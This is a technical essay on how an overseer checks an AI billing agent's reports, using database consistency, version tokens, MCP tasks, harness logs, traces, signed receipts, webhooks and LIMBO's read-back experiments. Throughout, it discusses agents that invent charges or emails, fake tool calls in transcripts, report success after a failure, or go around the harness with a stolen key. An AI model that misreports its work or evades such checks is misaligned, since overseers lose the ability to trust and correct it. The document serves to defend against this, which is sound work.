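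A strongly consistent read includes every write that committed before the read began. Reads in Amazon's DynamoDB database are eventually consistent unless the caller sets a parameter called ConsistentRead, which is not available for global secondary indexes. These indexes let callers find records by something other than their main key. If a company stored charges by charge number and used such an index to search them by customer, it could get a strongly consistent read only if it knew the charge number. If it used the operation identifier as the main key instead, an overseer could make a strongly consistent read even after a lost response.

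Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB offers five consistency levels, from strong to eventual. The default provides a narrower guarantee, called read-your-writes, that a session sees its own writes. Each write returns a session token, and a read that includes it returns data at least as recent as that write. Other programs can use the token too, so if the harness passes it to the overseer, the overseer gets the same guarantee as the agent. Without the token, the overseer may see older data.

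Amazon's Aurora database has a similar choice for deployments that span several regions. According to AWS's *Consistency is the new latency*, the SESSION level makes an agent wait until its own writes have reached the copy it reads from. The GLOBAL level makes a read wait until that copy has caught up with everything written before the read started. In the article's example, one agent sets the stock for a sale to 500 units in the eastern United States. Another agent in Mumbai reads a copy that is two seconds behind, finds 0 units and halts the sale. The Mumbai agent needed GLOBAL, because SESSION would have waited only for that agent's own writes and it had made none.

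### How a version token exposes a stale answer

A session token is one kind of version token, a marker that identifies a point in a database's history. Google's Zanzibar, which controls who may open which file or video across many Google products, uses version tokens called zookies. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then adds a new document to it. If Zanzibar checked Bob's access against permissions copied before the removal, Bob could read the new document. To prevent this, the application stores a zookie with the document when the document's content changes. Later access checks include the zookie, and Zanzibar answers them using permissions at least as recent as the zookie.

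The same idea works for C-204. Assume that the payment service numbers every change to its database and returns the number with each write. A check could then proceed as follows:

1. At 12:00:01, the service commits the charge as change 7,312 and returns that number. The harness stores it with the operation identifier.
2. At 12:00:05, the overseer asks for all charges to C-204, in data at least as recent as 7,312.
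3. The request reaches a copy that has applied changes only up to 7,290. Without the token, this copy would have returned an empty list. With the token, it has to wait, forward the request to a more recent copy, or return an error. The verifier answers "unknown".
4. At 12:00:40, the copy has reached change 7,315. The overseer asks again and gets the charge.

If the list at step 4 had been empty, lag could not have been the reason. Either someone had deleted the charge, or the harness had stored a number that did not belong to it. Some services don't accept a token with a read but do return the version of the data they used. The overseer can then compare that version with the change's number. An empty answer from version 7,290, for example, is no evidence about change 7,312. This works only if the two numbers come from the same sequence. Many services deliberately make their tokens unreadable,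 so only the service can compare them.

The service sends a token with its response, so after a timeout the harness usually doesn't have one. The overseer can then use a strong read, or request the service's current version and require data at least that recent. Both methods reveal a charge that has already committed, but they can't rule out one that hasn't committed yet.

| Promise about the read | What follows if the charge is missing |
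|---|---|
| Eventual | Nothing yet |
| Read-your-writes | None of the session's acknowledged writes made the charge; a timed-out write may have |
| At least as recent as a version token | No matching charge was in the database at that version |
| Strong | No matching charge had committed when the read began; one may still be in flight |

Version tokens can also protect writes. In a conditional write, the caller specifies the version it last saw, and the service rejects the write if the record has changed since. DynamoDB returns an error when this happens, and AWS recommends reading the record again and reconsidering the change. An agent could use this to avoid marking an invoice "paid" after someone else has changed it to "disputed".

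### Status reports for slow operations

Some operations take minutes or hours. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that a request to change something typically returns a result before the work is complete, and that the work can still fail afterwards. When a tool works this way, a success message means only that the service accepted the request. The overseer needs a status interface to check the work's progress.

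In HTTP, the web's basic protocol, response code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it. The code does not guarantee that the work will ever happen. A well-designed service sends a status address with the 202, and the caller checks that address until the work succeeds or fails. A harness that treats 202 like 200, the ordinary success code, will report to the model that a charge has gone through when it may still be in a queue.

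Google's cloud services instead return a long-running operation, an object that the caller can look up later by name. Once its "done" field is true, the object contains either a response or an error, so an overseer who checks only "done" would count failures as successes.

In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, users describe the state they want, and programs called controllers work to bring it about. Each description has a generation number, which rises when the user changes the description. When a controller updates its status report, it records the generation it was working from as `observedGeneration`, so a reader can tell whether the report reflects the latest change.

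Suppose an agent changes the requested number of running copies of a billing program from three to five, which raises the generation from 7 to 8. The status may still read "three copies available, all healthy", with observedGeneration at 7. That status is accurate for the old request, but an overseer who compares the two numbers will see that the controller has not yet seen the new request. When observedGeneration reaches 8, the controller has seen the change but may still be starting the extra copies, so the overseer also has to check that five copies are running the new version.

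### Long-running tasks in the Model Context Protocol

MCP now has its own status interface, called Tasks. The July 2026 revision moved it from the experimental part of the core protocol to an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server, the program that offers tools to agents, may answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status at intervals.

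The specification for the Model Context Protocol extension requires a server to wait until a query for a task would find it before returning the task's identifier, even if the server's own data is eventually consistent. A "not found" response immediately after creation therefore can't be due to lag. But this guarantee covers only the record of the task. If the task makes a charge, for example, that charge may take another minute to appear in the payment service's search results.

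The "completed" status includes tool calls that returned an error, so a declined card can end as a completed task whose result is marked `isError: true`. "Failed" is reserved for protocol faults. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but need not stop the work, and the task may still finish normally. An overseer who cancels a slow charge therefore can't conclude from the acknowledgement that C-204 won't pay.

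Servers may delete tasks after a stated lifetime, and a later query then returns "not found" even if the task succeeded. The new version has also dropped the method for listing tasks, because servers often could not safely decide which caller should see which task. If the response containing the task identifier gets lost, the client has no standard way to find the task again, and the overseer must look for the charge instead, using its operation identifier.

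### Whether MCP's hints bind anyone

MCP also lets a server describe a tool through annotations. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists four of them, each with a default that applies if the server leaves it out:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
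| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

A tool with no annotations therefore counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. That is the right assumption for an overseer, though the project admits that clients vary in how strictly they follow it.

The hints don't bind the server, which can mark a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the C# software kit's documentation, warns that none of the properties are guaranteed to describe the tool accurately. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of information it couldn't trust. The project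 now says that hints can help decide when to ask a user for confirmation, but anything that depends on a hint being true must be enforced elsewhere.

Even an accurate idempotentHint leaves out most of what a verifier needs. It is a single yes-or-no value, so it can't convey how long the service keeps an idempotency key, how far its search lags, or how long a timed-out request may stay in flight. According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations, there are six separate proposals for changes. The five that the project listed in March dealt mainly with trust, secrets, unsafe output and governance.

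Developers can use MCP's output schemas to specify the form of a tool's result. If a schema requires a charge number, a status and the operation identifier, the server must supply all three, and the harness can reject a result that lacks any of them. Schema validation checks only the form, so a made-up charge number in the right format would pass.

Li's research project LIMBO gives each tool a machine-readable contract modelled on MCP's annotations. The contract adds the fields that identify what a write was meant to do, the function for reading it back, the documented lag and an action that compensates for the write. Only the harness's recovery rules, not the model, can read the contract. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools, each registered as "read", "write" or "commit", where "commit" marks effects that are irreversible or reach beyond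 the caller's own area. The registration lists the fields that make up the idempotency key, and the tool can offer a verification step that reads the state again after a write. This is convenient, but the tool is then verifying its own write, so for a large charge an overseer may prefer a separate read of the payment service.

### A one-page inventory for each tool

For most services, the overseer has to collect the tool contract by hand from official documentation and tests. Zhu and colleagues' list of provider capabilities is a good starting point. They do not accept guarantees taken from a model's free-form output. The sheet below covers the two tools in the running case, with invented but plausible values.

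| Item | Charge tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operation identifier | In the charge's metadata; every read returns it | Receipt number in the subject line |
| Idempotency key | Accepted; the service remembers it for 24 hours | None |
| Read path | Retrieval by charge number; search by invoice or customer | Search of the Sent folder |
| Visibility lag | None for retrieval; usually under a minute for search, up to an hour in an outage | Up to 2 minutes |
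| In-flight bound | Not documented | Not documented |
| Meaning of a success response | The charge is final | The mail server accepted the message |
| Meaning of an error | "Card declined" is final; a timeout or server error settles nothing | "Invalid address" is final; a timeout settles nothing |
| Reversibility | Refund possible; the customer sees both entries | None |
| Evidence | Documentation, with date; lag measured in a test account | Documentation, with date |

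Several entries need more than a yes or no. Keys expire, so the sheet has to say how long the service retains them. It also has to say whether a read path shows the current state or the full history, because a search that hides refunded charges can't support the count in the postcondition. An in-flight bound may cover only the original request, and Zhu and colleagues list the limit for repeated attempts separately. They also record whether the service checks the agent's permission when it accepts a request or when it commits the request. If the service checks only on acceptance, withdrawing the agent's access at 12:00:02 won't stop a charge accepted at 12:00:01.

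Where the documentation doesn't give a guarantee, the entry should read "not documented", and the overseer should assume the worst case, as in MCP's defaults. The in-flight bound will often be undocumented, as it is for all of LIMBO's tools. Without that bound, an empty search after a timeout can't justify the answer "false" for either tool in the sheet above, however long the overseer waits. The harness can still safely repeat the charge request under the same key while the service retains that key. The email tool has no key, so a repeat could send C-204 a second receipt.

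## Confirming that the call was made: logs, traces and signed receipts

The harness's own log can show immediately whether an agent invented a charge, but only if the harness writes each entry before it sends the request. Suppose a harness logs each call only when the response arrives, and it crashes while waiting. The charge may then be real even though the log has no trace of it. A safer harness writes one entry before sending and another when it receives a response or gives up:

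- **12:00:00** Sending: operation inv-8841-charge, customer C-204, 48,000 cents, USD.
- **12:00:01** Response: success, charge number ch_7731.

Both entries exist by 12:00:05, and the second gives the overseer the charge number they need to retrieve the charge directly.

### From the model to the database

A charge request passes through five places on its way from the model to the payment service's database, and each can leave a record.

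| Place | Record | What it proves | Whom the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A tool call in the transcript | The transcript contains text that requests a charge | Everyone who can write to the transcript, which may include the agent |
| Harness | Log entries before sending and after the response | The harness tried to send the request, and what came back | Whoever runs the harness |
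| Network | The log of a gateway that all outgoing traffic passes through | Something went to the payment service at a certain time | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Service | A request log or audit log | The service received the request and gave a certain answer | The service |
| Database | The charge itself | The charge committed | The service, and the freshness of the read |

The transcript is the weakest of the five because it can contain faked tool calls, as in the incident METR investigated. A gateway log is harder for the agent to fake but usually contains little detail. Requests to payment services are encrypted, so a gateway that doesn't decrypt them can record the destination and time but not the customer or amount.

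Records closer to the database contain more information about the effect, but the service controls them and may release them late or not at all. The harness log is enough to catch an invented charge, as long as the agent can charge cards only through the harness's payment tool. An agent that can run shell commands and read the payment service's secret key could charge the card from the command line, and the log would contain a shell command instead of a charge. The simplest protection is to keep the key in the harness, where the agent cannot read it.

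### How tracing works

Many companies already record calls through distributed tracing, which developers use to find slow or failing steps in systems made up of many programs. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and some attributes. The program that starts a job creates a random trace identifier. Every program that does part of the job puts this identifier on its own spans, along with the identifier of the span that called it, so that software can later assemble all the spans into a tree. For the billing agent, the tree might look like this:

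- `invoke_agent billing` (4.1 seconds)
  - `chat` (1.6 seconds): the model decides to charge the customer
  - `execute_tool charge_customer` (0.9 seconds)
    - a web request to the payment service (0.8 seconds)
  - `execute_tool send_email` (0.4 seconds)

The programs can build this tree only if the identifiers travel with the requests. They usually travel in a short text called `traceparent`, defined by the web standards body W3C. It contains a format version, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, a calling-span identifier of 16 digits, and two digits of flags that show, among other things, whether the caller recorded its own span. For tool calls, the Model Context Protocol places `traceparent` in a field called `_meta`, next to the tool's arguments. A program can pass the identifiers on without recording anything itself, a distinction made in Google Cloud's tracing documentation.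 The payment company normally keeps its own spans private, so the billing company's trace ends with the web request.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, has drafted standard names for agents' spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that the name of a tool call's span starts with `execute_tool`, and that the span should include the tool's name, an identifier for the call if there is one and, if the call failed, the type of error. The arguments and result are left out unless developers switch them on, because they may contain sensitive information. A default span could therefore show that the agent called `charge_customer` without an error, but not that the customer was C-204 or that the amount was $480. A developer who doesn't want customer data in the traces can add the operation identifier as an extra attribute, which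 is enough to link the span to the invoice.

These names may still change. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August.

### Why a missing trace is weak evidence

A span for the charge is good evidence that the harness made the call. A missing span is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because tracing systems keep only a small sample of what they could record. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less often represents the rest very accurately. Such a sample is enough to measure how long charges usually take, but an overseer can't rely on it to check one particular charge.

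Bayes' rule shows how little a missing trace changes. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent invented the charge. An invented charge never leaves a trace, and with 1% sampling a real one has no trace 99% of the time. After finding no trace, the overseer should put the probability of invention at

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 10.1%.

If the harness instead kept a full log that missed only one real call in a thousand, the 0.99 would become 0.001, and a missing entry would raise the probability from 10% to about 99%.

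Some tracing systems use tail sampling, which means they wait for a whole trace to arrive before deciding whether to keep it. A company can use it to keep every trace that includes a charge or an error. But tail sampling can keep only the spans that reach it, and programs, which send spans in batches, can lose some before sending them. OpenTelemetry's C++ reference page *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions* gives a default delay of five seconds between batches and a default queue of 2,048 spans. When the queue is full, the library drops new spans. An overseer who looks at 12:00:05 might therefore find no trace because the program hasn't sent the batch yet. The collector, a program that gathers spans and forwards them, can also lose data. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the collector stops retrying a failed delivery after five minutes by default, and it needs persistent storage to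 protect its queue against a crash.

Cloud audit logs have delays too. An overseer might use CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a customer's AWS account, to check an agent that manages servers or databases. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a call and adds that "This time is not guaranteed." CloudTrail also delivers only the events that match the customer's settings. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, the default settings exclude data events, which are operations on the contents of a resource. Under those settings, CloudTrail would never log an agent's change to a customer record in a DynamoDB table.

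The harness therefore needs a separate, unsampled log for writes. It should not send a write until it has safely stored that write's first log entry. This could occasionally block a charge when the log's disk is full, but it lets the overseer treat a missing entry as proof that the harness sent nothing. Volume is unlikely to be an obstacle, since OpenTelemetry suggests sampling for systems that produce 1,000 or more traces per second, far more than most billing agents would.

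### Receipts signed by the harness

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can add a charge that never happened. A receipt is a record of a tool call with a cryptographic signature, made by the harness or the receiving service and never by the model. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a harness called NabaOS that creates one for every tool call. For the C-204 charge, it would contain roughly the following:

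| Field | Content | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique identifier for the receipt | Yes |
| Tool name | `charge_customer` | Yes |
| Input hash | A hash of the arguments | Yes |
| Output hash | A hash of the raw response | Yes |
| Timestamp | 12:00:01 | Yes |
| Duration | 900 milliseconds | No |
| Result count | 1 | No |
| Facts | C-204; 48,000; USD; succeeded | No |

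A hash is a fixed-length code computed from data of any length. NabaOS uses the standard SHA-256 function, so changing one digit of the amount would produce a completely different hash. An overseer who knows the exact arguments the harness should have sent can hash them and compare the result with the input hash. A mismatch shows that something differs but not what, so the harness should also keep the arguments.

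The signature is an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(*K*, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp).

The harness holds the key *K* and doesn't expose it to the model. To check a receipt, a program recomputes the signature with *K* and compares it with the one on the receipt. A model can make up a plausible receipt identifier, but it can't produce a valid signature for it without *K*.

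Basu describes the result count as protected, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change 48,000 to 84,000 under "facts" without invalidating the signature. The overseer would notice only by checking the raw response against the output hash. A developer who adopts this design should sign every field.

Checking an HMAC requires the same key as making one, so anyone who can verify these receipts can also forge them. That may be acceptable within one company, but a customer who disputes the charge would have no reason to accept one as proof.

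### Matching the agent's words to receipts

A valid receipt is useful only if the overseer can link it to what the agent claimed. In NabaOS this works as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the tool's output together with the receipt's identifier.
2. The model writes its reply and tags each factual claim with a type and, where relevant, a receipt identifier. Basu takes the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. They include direct tool output, inference, an outside source and absence.
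3. A program checks each claim according to its type. For "I charged C-204 $480", it finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the customer and amount with the recorded facts. For an inference, it checks only that the facts behind it exist.
4. The user sees the reply with a trust level attached.

The rule for absence can mislead in eventually consistent systems. NabaOS accepts "there are no earlier charges for this invoice" if the receipt for the search has a result count of zero. The receipt correctly records that the search found nothing, but the index could still be missing a charge. An agent relying on the verified claim could then charge C-204 again.

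Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages, of which 600 were correct and 1,200 had one of six kinds of error inserted. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught fewer inferences stated as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught 45% of errors and took three to five seconds. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%, and the six kinds of error were equally common.

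The 94.2% probably overstates how well the method would check the C-204 report. Basu created invented calls by inserting references to call identifiers that did not exist, which a program can detect by looking them up. The billing agent's sentence, "I charged customer C-204 $480", contains no identifier to look up. Claude also added the tags only about 92% of the time, and open-weight models about 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged reply as having no evidence behind it.

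The zero-knowledge proofs mentioned in Basu's title prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. They take minutes per query and would not settle the C-204 case, because a model can run exactly as designed and still write that it charged a card when it didn't.

### A proxy that checks ordinary sentences

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a tool that checks ordinary sentences without relying on the model to tag them. The tool includes a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent's software and each tool server and signs a receipt for every call. It signs with Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme in which a private key creates signatures and a public key verifies them. An overseer with the public key can check receipts but can't forge them.

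Each receipt has two true-or-false fields, `executed` and `ok`:

| What happened | `executed` | `ok` |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finished normally | True | True |
| The tool ran and returned an error | True | False |
| The tool server rejected the request before running it | False | False |
| The tool server crashed during the call | True | False |

In tests with ten calls of each kind, the proxy classified all 40 correctly. After a crash, "ok: false" is no more conclusive than a timeout, because the tool server may have passed the charge on to the payment company before it crashed.

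A small language model that runs on an ordinary processor checks the agent's reply for sentences claiming a completed action. A second step searches for a receipt that records success and matches the claimed action and target. This method was right on 93.2% of 250 prepared examples, compared with 86.8% for the better of two much larger models acting as judges. However, 100 of those examples came from conversations in which the agent had no tools, so there were no receipts to match.

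Maxwell also ran 60 live conversations through the proxy. The tool caught 25 of the 26 false claims but flagged 13 of the 34 accurate replies, a false alarm rate of 38%. Seven of the 13 were accurate reports of the form "attempted X, but failed", which the tool split at the comma and treated as claims of success. The other six involved tool names it didn't recognise.

Maxwell accepts these false alarms because each one only triggers a retry of the reply, but a human overseer would soon tire of them. Suppose one success claim in nine is false, as in Advani's airline runs. Of 900 claims, 100 would be false, and the tool would flag about 96 of them. At the same rate of false alarms, it would also flag about 306 of the 800 true claims, so about three out of four warnings would be mistaken. An overseer can avoid most of these false alarms by having the agent report each write in a fixed form that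 includes the operation identifier. A program can then compare the identifier with the receipts without interpreting prose.

### A real receipt for the wrong claim

An agent could also support a false claim with a genuine receipt, for example by citing last month's $480 charge to C-204. The signature would be valid, and the customer and amount would match.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested how often a checker notices such a swap. Their agents answered questions from documents, and the researchers moved claims, evidence and execution records between runs. When the checker had a citation and a separate trace, it caught only 18% of the swapped claims. Giving both records the same run identifier raised this to 23%. The rate reached 99% when each receipt contained a single hash of everything together, which in simplified form is

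*D* = SHA-256(execution record | claim | position of the claim in the answer | evidence | run and source versions).

Changing any one part changes *D*, so the checker detects any claim that has been moved to another run. The method assumes that the program recording the run does not falsify the record. It also doesn't test whether the evidence supports the claim, which Hu and colleagues measure separately.

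For a charge, the operation identifier largely prevents an old receipt from being used as evidence of a new call. Last month's receipt has a different identifier among its arguments, so it can't support a claim about inv-8841-charge.

### Signed messages from the service

Harness receipts record only what happened at the harness's end of the connection. To learn what happened at the other end, an overseer can use webhooks, which are messages that a service sends to an address the customer has registered whenever something happens, such as a successful charge. Payment services such as Stripe sign these messages, typically with an HMAC over the content and a timestamp. The customer's receiving program recomputes the HMAC with a shared secret and rejects any message that is too old or whose HMAC doesn't match.

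Webhooks are most useful after a timeout. If the service committed the C-204 charge but its response got lost, the webhook still delivers the charge number. If the harness put its operation identifier in the charge's metadata, the webhook normally includes that too.

A missing webhook proves little, because delivery can be slow or the receiving program may be down. Services resend messages that the receiver doesn't acknowledge, so the overseer may get the same webhook twice. Copies with the same event number describe one charge, but two events with different charge numbers for invoice 8841 mean that the customer paid twice.

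Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes extending this idea to every service an agent calls. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, a call produces a receipt in four steps:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the billing company.
2. The service carries out the request, or refuses it, and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, a status ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
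3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own private key and submits it to a public log that allows additions but no changes.
4. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt even if an attacker controls both. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log.

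Sello's log would have delays, since Figuera recommends that services answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. So a missing Sello receipt, like a missing webhook, doesn't prove that the service received nothing.

Sello could also hide a duplicate action. To guard against a service re-issuing old receipts, it counts receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action, input hash and output hash, and fall within the same second. Two charges would normally have different charge numbers in their output, so they would remain separate. But if a mail service returned only "accepted" each time, two identical emails sent within the same second would count as one.

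The main obstacle is that services have to choose to issue these receipts. Figuera writes that "in 2026, that adoption is zero", and suggests that regulation or payment systems could give services a reason to start. For now, an overseer will mostly have to rely on webhooks.

### What came back and what the service accepted

A harness receipt proves what the harness sent and what came back, while a receipt from the service proves what the service reports having accepted. If the acknowledgement is lost, the harness receipt contains only a timeout, but the service's receipt has the status "success". If the call is redelivered, the harness has one receipt and the service may have issued two.

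They also require trust in different parties. A company that runs its own harness can reasonably rely on the harness's receipts. Figuera objects to Basu's design because, when a company rents the agent from a vendor that also runs the harness, the vendor could forge the receipts and has an interest in reporting success. A dishonest or faulty service can also sign a receipt for a charge it never made, and Maxwell's proxy would then sign an accurate record of the false response.

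The overseer should check which service signed the receipt. Many agents reach a payment company through an MCP server, which may be a small adapter that the billing company runs itself. A receipt signed by the adapter proves only that the request reached the adapter, and the payment company may never have received it.

Neither kind of receipt proves that the effect lasted or that the agent made the right charge. The payment company might reverse the charge an hour later after a fraud check, and both receipts would still be valid. If the agent charged C-240 instead of C-204, both receipts would accurately record the wrong charge, and only a comparison with the postcondition would reveal the mistake.

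### When a record counts as independent

Evidence about an agent's actions is independent only if the agent can't write, change, delete or sign it. Maxwell warns that untrusted code running under the same user account as the proxy can read a signing key stored on disk, so the proxy needs its own account or container. A webhook secret needs the same protection, because an agent that could read it could send the company a validly signed message about a charge that never happened.

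The Sent folder in the C-204 case may fail this condition. Many email programs send a message through one connection and then save a copy to the Sent folder through another. An agent with full access to the mailbox could save a message there without sending it. The mail server's delivery log is better evidence if the agent has no access to it.

The overseer also has to read the evidence with their own credentials and over their own connection. If they ask the agent to fetch the log, they are still relying on the agent's account. Read-only access is enough, and it prevents the overseer from changing the records by accident.

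Signed logs can reveal tampering by others. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes hashes and signatures that show whether a log file was later changed or deleted. Maxwell's proxy links its entries in a chain, and each entry contains a hash of the chain so far, so nobody can remove one from the middle unnoticed. Someone could still delete the newest entries and leave a shorter valid chain, unless the overseer keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The overseer should also get the public key from a separate source, because an attacker who replaced the whole log could include a matching key.

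### The C-204 charge

This example assumes that the harness logs every write before sending it, that only the harness holds the payment key, and that the overseer has read-only access to the log and the webhook records. At 12:00:05, the overseer looks up inv-8841-charge in both.

| Harness log | Webhooks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | None | The agent invented the charge |
| No entry | A $480 charge with no operation identifier | The agent didn't make this charge through the harness; a colleague may have entered it, or somebody else has the key |
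| Success, with a charge number | None yet | The service reported a charge, so the empty search is probably due to lag |
| "Card declined" | None | The agent received a failure and reported a success |
| Timeout | One matching charge | The charge committed and the acknowledgement got lost |
| Timeout | None | Unknown: the request may be lost or in flight, or the charge may have committed |
| One request sent | Two matching charges with different numbers | The customer paid twice |

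If the log contains only a timeout, the agent had no basis for reporting "I charged customer C-204". If a webhook later shows that the charge went through, the report was true by luck. An overseer deciding how far to trust the agent should still count the unsupported report against it, even though the customer's account is correct.

The overseer has to look up the email separately. If the log contains a successful response for the charge but no entry for the emailed receipt, the overseer knows at 12:00:05 that the agent made up the email, but still needs to read back the charge. Once they have confirmed the charge, they can have the harness send the receipt without risking a duplicate, because no earlier email request is pending.

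## Reading back the result: how long to wait and what an absence shows

The harness log can reveal an invented receipt within seconds, but it can't show whether a charge the harness sent went through. If the log records a request and then a timeout, C-204 may have paid $480 or nothing. To find out, the overseer needs a read-back, a query after the write that checks whether the write's postcondition holds.

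If the query returns a successful charge of 48,000 cents with the identifier inv-8841-charge, that one match is enough to confirm the charge, however late it comes, because a charge that never happened has practically no chance of leaving such a record. An empty result is weaker evidence that the charge didn't happen, and its strength depends on how likely a real charge was to have appeared by then.

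A match also outweighs a later empty read. If the service answers from several copies of its data, the overseer may find the charge on an up-to-date copy at 12:00:45 and miss it at 12:00:50 on one that hasn't updated yet. The verifier should therefore save a match as soon as it finds one.

### LIMBO's services, faults and ledger

Li's LIMBO provides the most detailed evidence on how agents use read-backs. It simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Lists of charges, database rows and deployments are always current. The ticket search and the Sent folder lag by up to two minutes. Posts on Weibo take up to three minutes to appear, and an agent can't read back posts on X at all.

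Each task is a routine piece of office work, such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. LIMBO then interferes with one of the writes in one of twelve ways:

| What the agent sees | What LIMBO did with the request |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Never executed it |
| Timeout | Executed it and dropped the response |
| Timeout | Executed it 90 seconds after sending |
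| Timeout | Executed it between 40 seconds and 2 hours after sending |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | Never executed it |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | Executed it anyway |
| Timeout on a batch of rows | Executed the first half |
| Success | Executed it twice |
| "Unavailable, try later", a rate limit, a lasting outage, or a renamed field | Did not execute it (four separate faults) |

The agent can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask for help from a simulated operator, who replies after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, a program that uses no language model compares the task with a ledger of every committed effect. An episode counts as "exactly once" if every required effect is in place, none happened too often, and the agent damaged no unrelated record. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using one minimal harness and three production harnesses.

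### Why reading back cannot rule out a late charge

Li's Proposition 1 says that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one charge if a timed-out request may still commit at any later time. It applies to a write that is not idempotent and has no idempotency key. The write times out at *t*₀, and the proof compares two possible worlds:

- In *W*ₐᵦₛₑₙₜ, the request never executes.
- In *W*ₗₐₜₑ, the request executes at *t*₀ + δ.

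Let π be any policy for recovering from the timeout that acts only on what it observes, and let λ be the visibility lag. The proposition states that if π always completes the task in *W*ₐᵦₛₑₙₜ within a time *T* of the timeout, then for every δ > *T* + λ, π always creates a duplicate in *W*ₗₐₜₑ. The proof has four steps:

1. In *W*ₐᵦₛₑₙₜ, the original request will never produce a charge. To complete the task, π has to send the charge again, at some time *t*ᵣ no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
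2. In *W*ₗₐₜₑ, the original charge becomes visible only at *t*₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every read returns the same result in both worlds.
3. Because δ > *T* + λ, the time *t*ᵣ falls within that period. At *t*ᵣ, π has seen exactly the same things in both worlds, so it also sends the charge again in *W*ₗₐₜₑ.
4. The original request then commits as well, and the customer has paid twice.

Suppose the C-204 charge times out at 12:00, the lag is one minute, and the agent's policy is to resolve every timeout within ten minutes. The agent searches at 12:01, 12:05 and 12:09, finds nothing, and sends the charge again at 12:10. If the original commits at 12:12, C-204 is charged twice and pays $960. Searching every second would not have prevented this, because the original charge had not yet committed when the agent sent the second one.

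The condition δ > *T* + λ is stricter than necessary. The two worlds look the same until *t*₀ + δ + λ, so the proof works for any δ > *T* − λ. In the example, an original charge that committed at 12:09:30 would have stayed invisible until 12:10:30, and the agent would still have duplicated it. With a longer lag, more late charges can therefore be duplicated.

A policy can avoid a double charge by never resending the request, but then the invoice stays unpaid in *W*ₐᵦₛₑₙₜ. If the service guarantees that no request commits more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and read once, and an empty result is then conclusive. An idempotency key also solves the problem, because it makes the second request harmless.

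The same argument applies to an overseer who never sends anything and only rules on whether the charge can still happen. If there is no limit on how long a request can be in flight, an overseer who always rules within ten minutes that a lost request will never take effect will also rule this, wrongly, when the request is just slow.

### How agents fared after a read-back

Li's results match the distinction the proposition makes. The table gives the share of episodes in which agents duplicated the write, for the six strongest models and two weaker ones. A ninth model, GPT-4.1, did not complete all its runs, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.

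| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the acknowledgement got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 seconds after sending | 56% | about 70% |
| Executed twice by redelivery | 74% | 75% |

After a lost acknowledgement, the frontier models usually read back first, found the effect and continued. After a late commit, they also usually read back first, but found nothing because the write had not yet committed. Of the 297 episodes in which an agent resent the write within a minute, 69% ended in a duplicate. In almost all of the 84 episodes in which the agent never resent it, the write took effect exactly once.

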